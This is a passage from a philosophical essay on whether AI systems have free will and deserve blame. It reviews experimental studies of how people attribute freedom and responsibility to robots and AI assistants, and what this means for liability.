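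Much of this dispute is about the term "moral agent", since Floridi and Sanders don't claim that a program deserves blame and Johnson doesn't deny that it can do harm. Johnson's more practical worry is that calling a program a moral agent draws attention away from the people who built it. This could happen, but Floridi and Sanders's definition doesn't excuse those people, because several parties can be accountable for the same harm.

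### What depends on the answer

If an AI system lacks free will, some questions about it have different answers and others don't:

| Question | Does lacking free will change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Does it deserve blame or punishment for what it did? | Yes. It has no basic desert |
| Do its choices deserve respect as those of an autonomous being? | Perhaps |
| What will it probably do next? | No |
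| What safeguards does it need? | No |
| Are its makers liable for the harm it does? | Mostly no |

Whether an AI needs free will to be autonomous depends on the kind of autonomy. A drone that operates for months without supervision is autonomous in the engineering sense, whether or not it has free will. But if people should respect someone's choices because they are freely made, that reason doesn't apply to an AI assistant without free will. The assistant could still have interests that matter, as animals may, if it can suffer.

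Engineers need to know an AI assistant's tendencies and situation to predict what it will do. To choose safeguards, they also need to know how much damage it could do and how quickly someone could stop it.

A company's liability for harm doesn't usually depend on whether the product or person that caused it has free will. A manufacturer can be liable for faulty brakes, and an employer can be liable for a driver's negligence. Free will could matter where a court treats someone's free and deliberate act as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. A company might then try to argue that its AI chose freely, but that defence would fail if the AI has no free will.

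## What people believe about free will and blame in machines

A company that claimed in court that its AI had chosen freely would need a judge or jury to take the claim seriously. Psychologists and philosophers have tested how people react to such claims, usually by describing an imaginary robot and asking whether it has free will or deserves blame.

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked 25 people in Spain about John, who is sitting in his self-driving car. In one version, John isn't touching the steering wheel, and participants said whether the car acted freely. In the other, he is touching it, and they said whether John did. Participants attributed freedom to John significantly more often than to the car, and Astobiza concludes that the public doesn't think machines have free will.

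List cites this survey as evidence of a broadly negative public view, but the survey is too weak to show much. The sample was tiny, and Astobiza collected no information about the participants. He doesn't report how many answered yes for the car, so we know only that John scored higher than it did. The question is also ambiguous, since a car moves freely in one sense if nobody is steering it.

### Choice or a soul

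In 2014 Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle ran two experiments to test whether people think free will requires a soul or only the ability to choose (Brown University, 2014). In one, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents that broke rules in seven ways, then rated how much blame it deserved and what it was capable of. The agents were an ordinary human, an "akratic" human who couldn't use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an AI in a human body, and an advanced robot. The table shows the clearest results.

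| Agent | Does it have a soul? | Can it choose? | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Akratic human | Yes | No | Least |
| Cyborg | No | Yes | Most |
| Robot | No | No | Least |

Participants attributed free will mainly to agents that they thought could choose intentionally and weren't under anyone else's control, and having a soul made little difference. In the other experiment, 68% of the 124 participants said they believed in souls, but whether an agent had a soul had a statistical influence of only 7% on judgments of free will and none on blame.

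People give a different answer when researchers ask about souls directly. In *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, 77.1% of American and 82.8% of Singaporean participants agreed that free will needs an immaterial soul. Five experiments with 1,596 people in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) may explain the conflict. Participants judged an agent without a soul to have less free will, but only because they thought it was less able to make conscious decisions. So people may assume that choosing requires a soul until they read about a character, like the cyborg, who plainly chooses without one.

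If that's right, a widespread belief in souls needn't stop people from attributing free will to an AI agent. Monroe's volunteers denied the robot free will because they thought it couldn't choose, and they might have reached a different judgment about an assistant that visibly weighs its options. Freedom from other people's control is a harder condition for the email assistant to meet, because its developers trained it and its user gives it orders, but it isn't one of List's three conditions.

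### Whether the machine has to feel something

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, offers evidence that consciousness is central to how people think about free will. In one of his studies, participants imagined robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One robot, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants who read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate tended to judge Sal free and responsible, while those who read that the robots do none of these things tended not to. The descriptions differed in both feeling and deliberation, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

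In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall gave 324 students at Georgia State University a story about either humans or humanoid robots doing the same things, such as freeing a dog's trapped paw or hesitating between two breakfast cereals. The students rated statements about these characters from 1 to 7, and attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans. The robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so many students may have been unsure.

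Some of the students read that the robots had learned from experience, and others read that programmers had given the robots everything they needed in advance. The description they read had no detectable effect on any rating, which is surprising if people think machines aren't free because machines "just follow their programming". Nahmias and colleagues suggest that a few sentences may not be enough to change people's assumption that robots are preprogrammed.

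In a further experiment, 278 students read that the robots either were conscious or only appeared to be:

- Ratings of free will were about 0.3 points higher for the conscious robots. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- Ratings of moral responsibility didn't differ detectably, and neither did ratings of the robots' ability to reason and reflect.
- The effect on free will almost vanished once the researchers took into account how much emotion each student thought the robots could feel. Sensations, such as smelling food, didn't explain the effect.

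Nahmias and colleagues call emotions such as guilt, pride and regret Strawsonian, after Peter Strawson (Galen Strawson's father), who argued that holding people responsible depends on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. They propose that people see an agent as free only if things matter to it, and that nothing can matter to an agent without feelings.

The data fit this proposal but don't establish it. The students rated emotions and free will in the same questionnaire, so someone who tends to treat robots as people would have rated both highly. The word "robot" may itself also affect the ratings. Nahmias (2019), in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?*, also describes scenarios with aliens, and his group reports that most people seem to assume that aliens are conscious and have free will.

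*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* uses work by Shepherd and Nahmias to argue against List. It cites Shepherd for the claim that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious, but Shepherd found a tendency, not a strict rule. It also argues that a system without guilt or pride can't be meaningfully responsible, but in the experiment by Nahmias and colleagues, describing the robots as conscious had no detectable effect on how responsible the students thought the robots were.

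### Determinism and chance

*Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025) describes a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. If Mia has a bagel for breakfast there, the causes go back to the beginning of the universe. When researchers ask whether anyone in such a universe could be morally responsible for anything, people tend to say no.

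They may be misunderstanding the question, though. Some people wrongly take determinism to mean that thoughts make no difference to actions. Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, found that this mistake explained why people who think the mind is physical seemed to have a different concept of free will from people who don't. With the mistake corrected, both groups still regarded free will as incompatible with determinism, but not with chance. In 2025 Carstensen and three colleagues published an article whose title states that "dualists and physicalists agree" on the incompatibility.

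List cites the article because it suggests that people think of a free choice as a fork in the road, as he does. But the article also creates a problem for him, because his theory says an agent can have alternatives even if physics is deterministic. If ordinary people deny this, he departs from common sense on a central point. He could answer that they would agree with him if they distinguished what physics leaves open from what an agent's beliefs and goals leave open. To test that, researchers would have to explain the distinction to participants before asking them.

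If an engineer showed people that an assistant using greedy decoding always gives the same reply to a given prompt, those with the concept of free will that Carstensen describes would probably deny that the assistant has free will. They might be more willing to attribute it to an assistant that samples using physical noise. Van Inwagen's worry that an undetermined choice is just a matter of chance doesn't seem to be part of the ordinary concept.

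### Blaming a robot

In 2015 Malle and colleagues gave people a version of the trolley problem in which a human or a robot could pull a lever, sacrificing one person to save four. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), people expected the robot to pull the lever more than they expected the human to, and they judged the human less severely than the robot for not pulling it. The paper also describes a set of more than 80 randomised experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

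People can blame something without thinking it is free. A driver who blames the brakes for a crash means only that the brakes failed. So when people blame a robot, they may be speaking loosely, really blaming its maker, or imagining that the robot has a mind.

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested the first of these explanations in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). They described a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risks causing serious harm, and participants blamed all three to a similar degree. Participants were generally unwilling to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only figuratively, even when given that option. They blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may be reluctant to excuse the responsible humans once someone has been hurt.

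In a related experiment from the same year, Kneer and Stuart described an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants blamed the system more if they thought it knew about the risk, and they were more likely to think so if it was described as more sophisticated. This supports the explanation that people blame machines because they imagine a mind in them. It also counts against the idea that blame for the machine is really blame for the people behind it, because participants who read about a more sophisticated system shifted some blame from its user to the system.

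Few experiments have asked the same people about both blame and free will. In Monroe's experiments the two judgments went together, and people attributed little blame or free will to the robot. In the experiment by Nahmias and colleagues they differed slightly, since describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of free will but not of responsibility. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that the two judgments depend on different things, because people judged machines more as they judge humans when the machines seemed better able to plan and act, but not when they seemed better able to feel.

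Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that changing people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on their moral judgments, and they suggest that people instead consider the particular agent's ability to choose. Someone could therefore blame an email assistant for leaking a client's message while denying that machines have free will. Some people may also use blame to demand that somebody fix the assistant, a form of forward-looking responsibility that free will skeptics accept.

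### What these findings can establish

Such experiments are relevant to any theory that claims to describe the ordinary concept of free will. List says his three conditions are meant to capture a commonsense understanding. The finding that people look for intentional choice supports this claim. The findings about emotion and determinism count against it, though the evidence about emotion is much weaker.

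The experiments can't settle whether an AI system has free will. A survey can show that people understand free will as unconstrained conscious choice, as Vonasch and colleagues claim, but it can't show whether the email assistant is conscious. If most people took its fluent apology as a sign of guilt, they might wrongly attribute free will to it.

People's reactions can still affect what happens after an AI causes harm. If jurors respond like the participants in the fertiliser experiment, a company might reduce its share of the blame by stressing how intelligent its system is. That would hurt the client whose message the assistant leaked, because she can't collect damages from software.

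Real jurors and users may respond differently from the participants in these studies, however. The students in Nahmias and colleagues' experiments were about 20 years old on average, and roughly 70% were women. The stories also told participants whether the robot was conscious, which nobody can tell the user of a real assistant. Astobiza submitted his paper in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and the experiments on robots are older.

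*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans' tendency to see minds in AI systems increased between 2021 and 2023. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences, and people who used it more often tended to give higher ratings. If people attribute free will to systems they think have feelings, they may do so more as they use these systems more, whether or not the systems change.

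A more informative study would recruit people who already let an LLM agent handle their email. After the agent made a real mistake, researchers would ask them whether it acted freely, whether it could feel anything, and how much of the blame belonged to the agent, its user and its developer.
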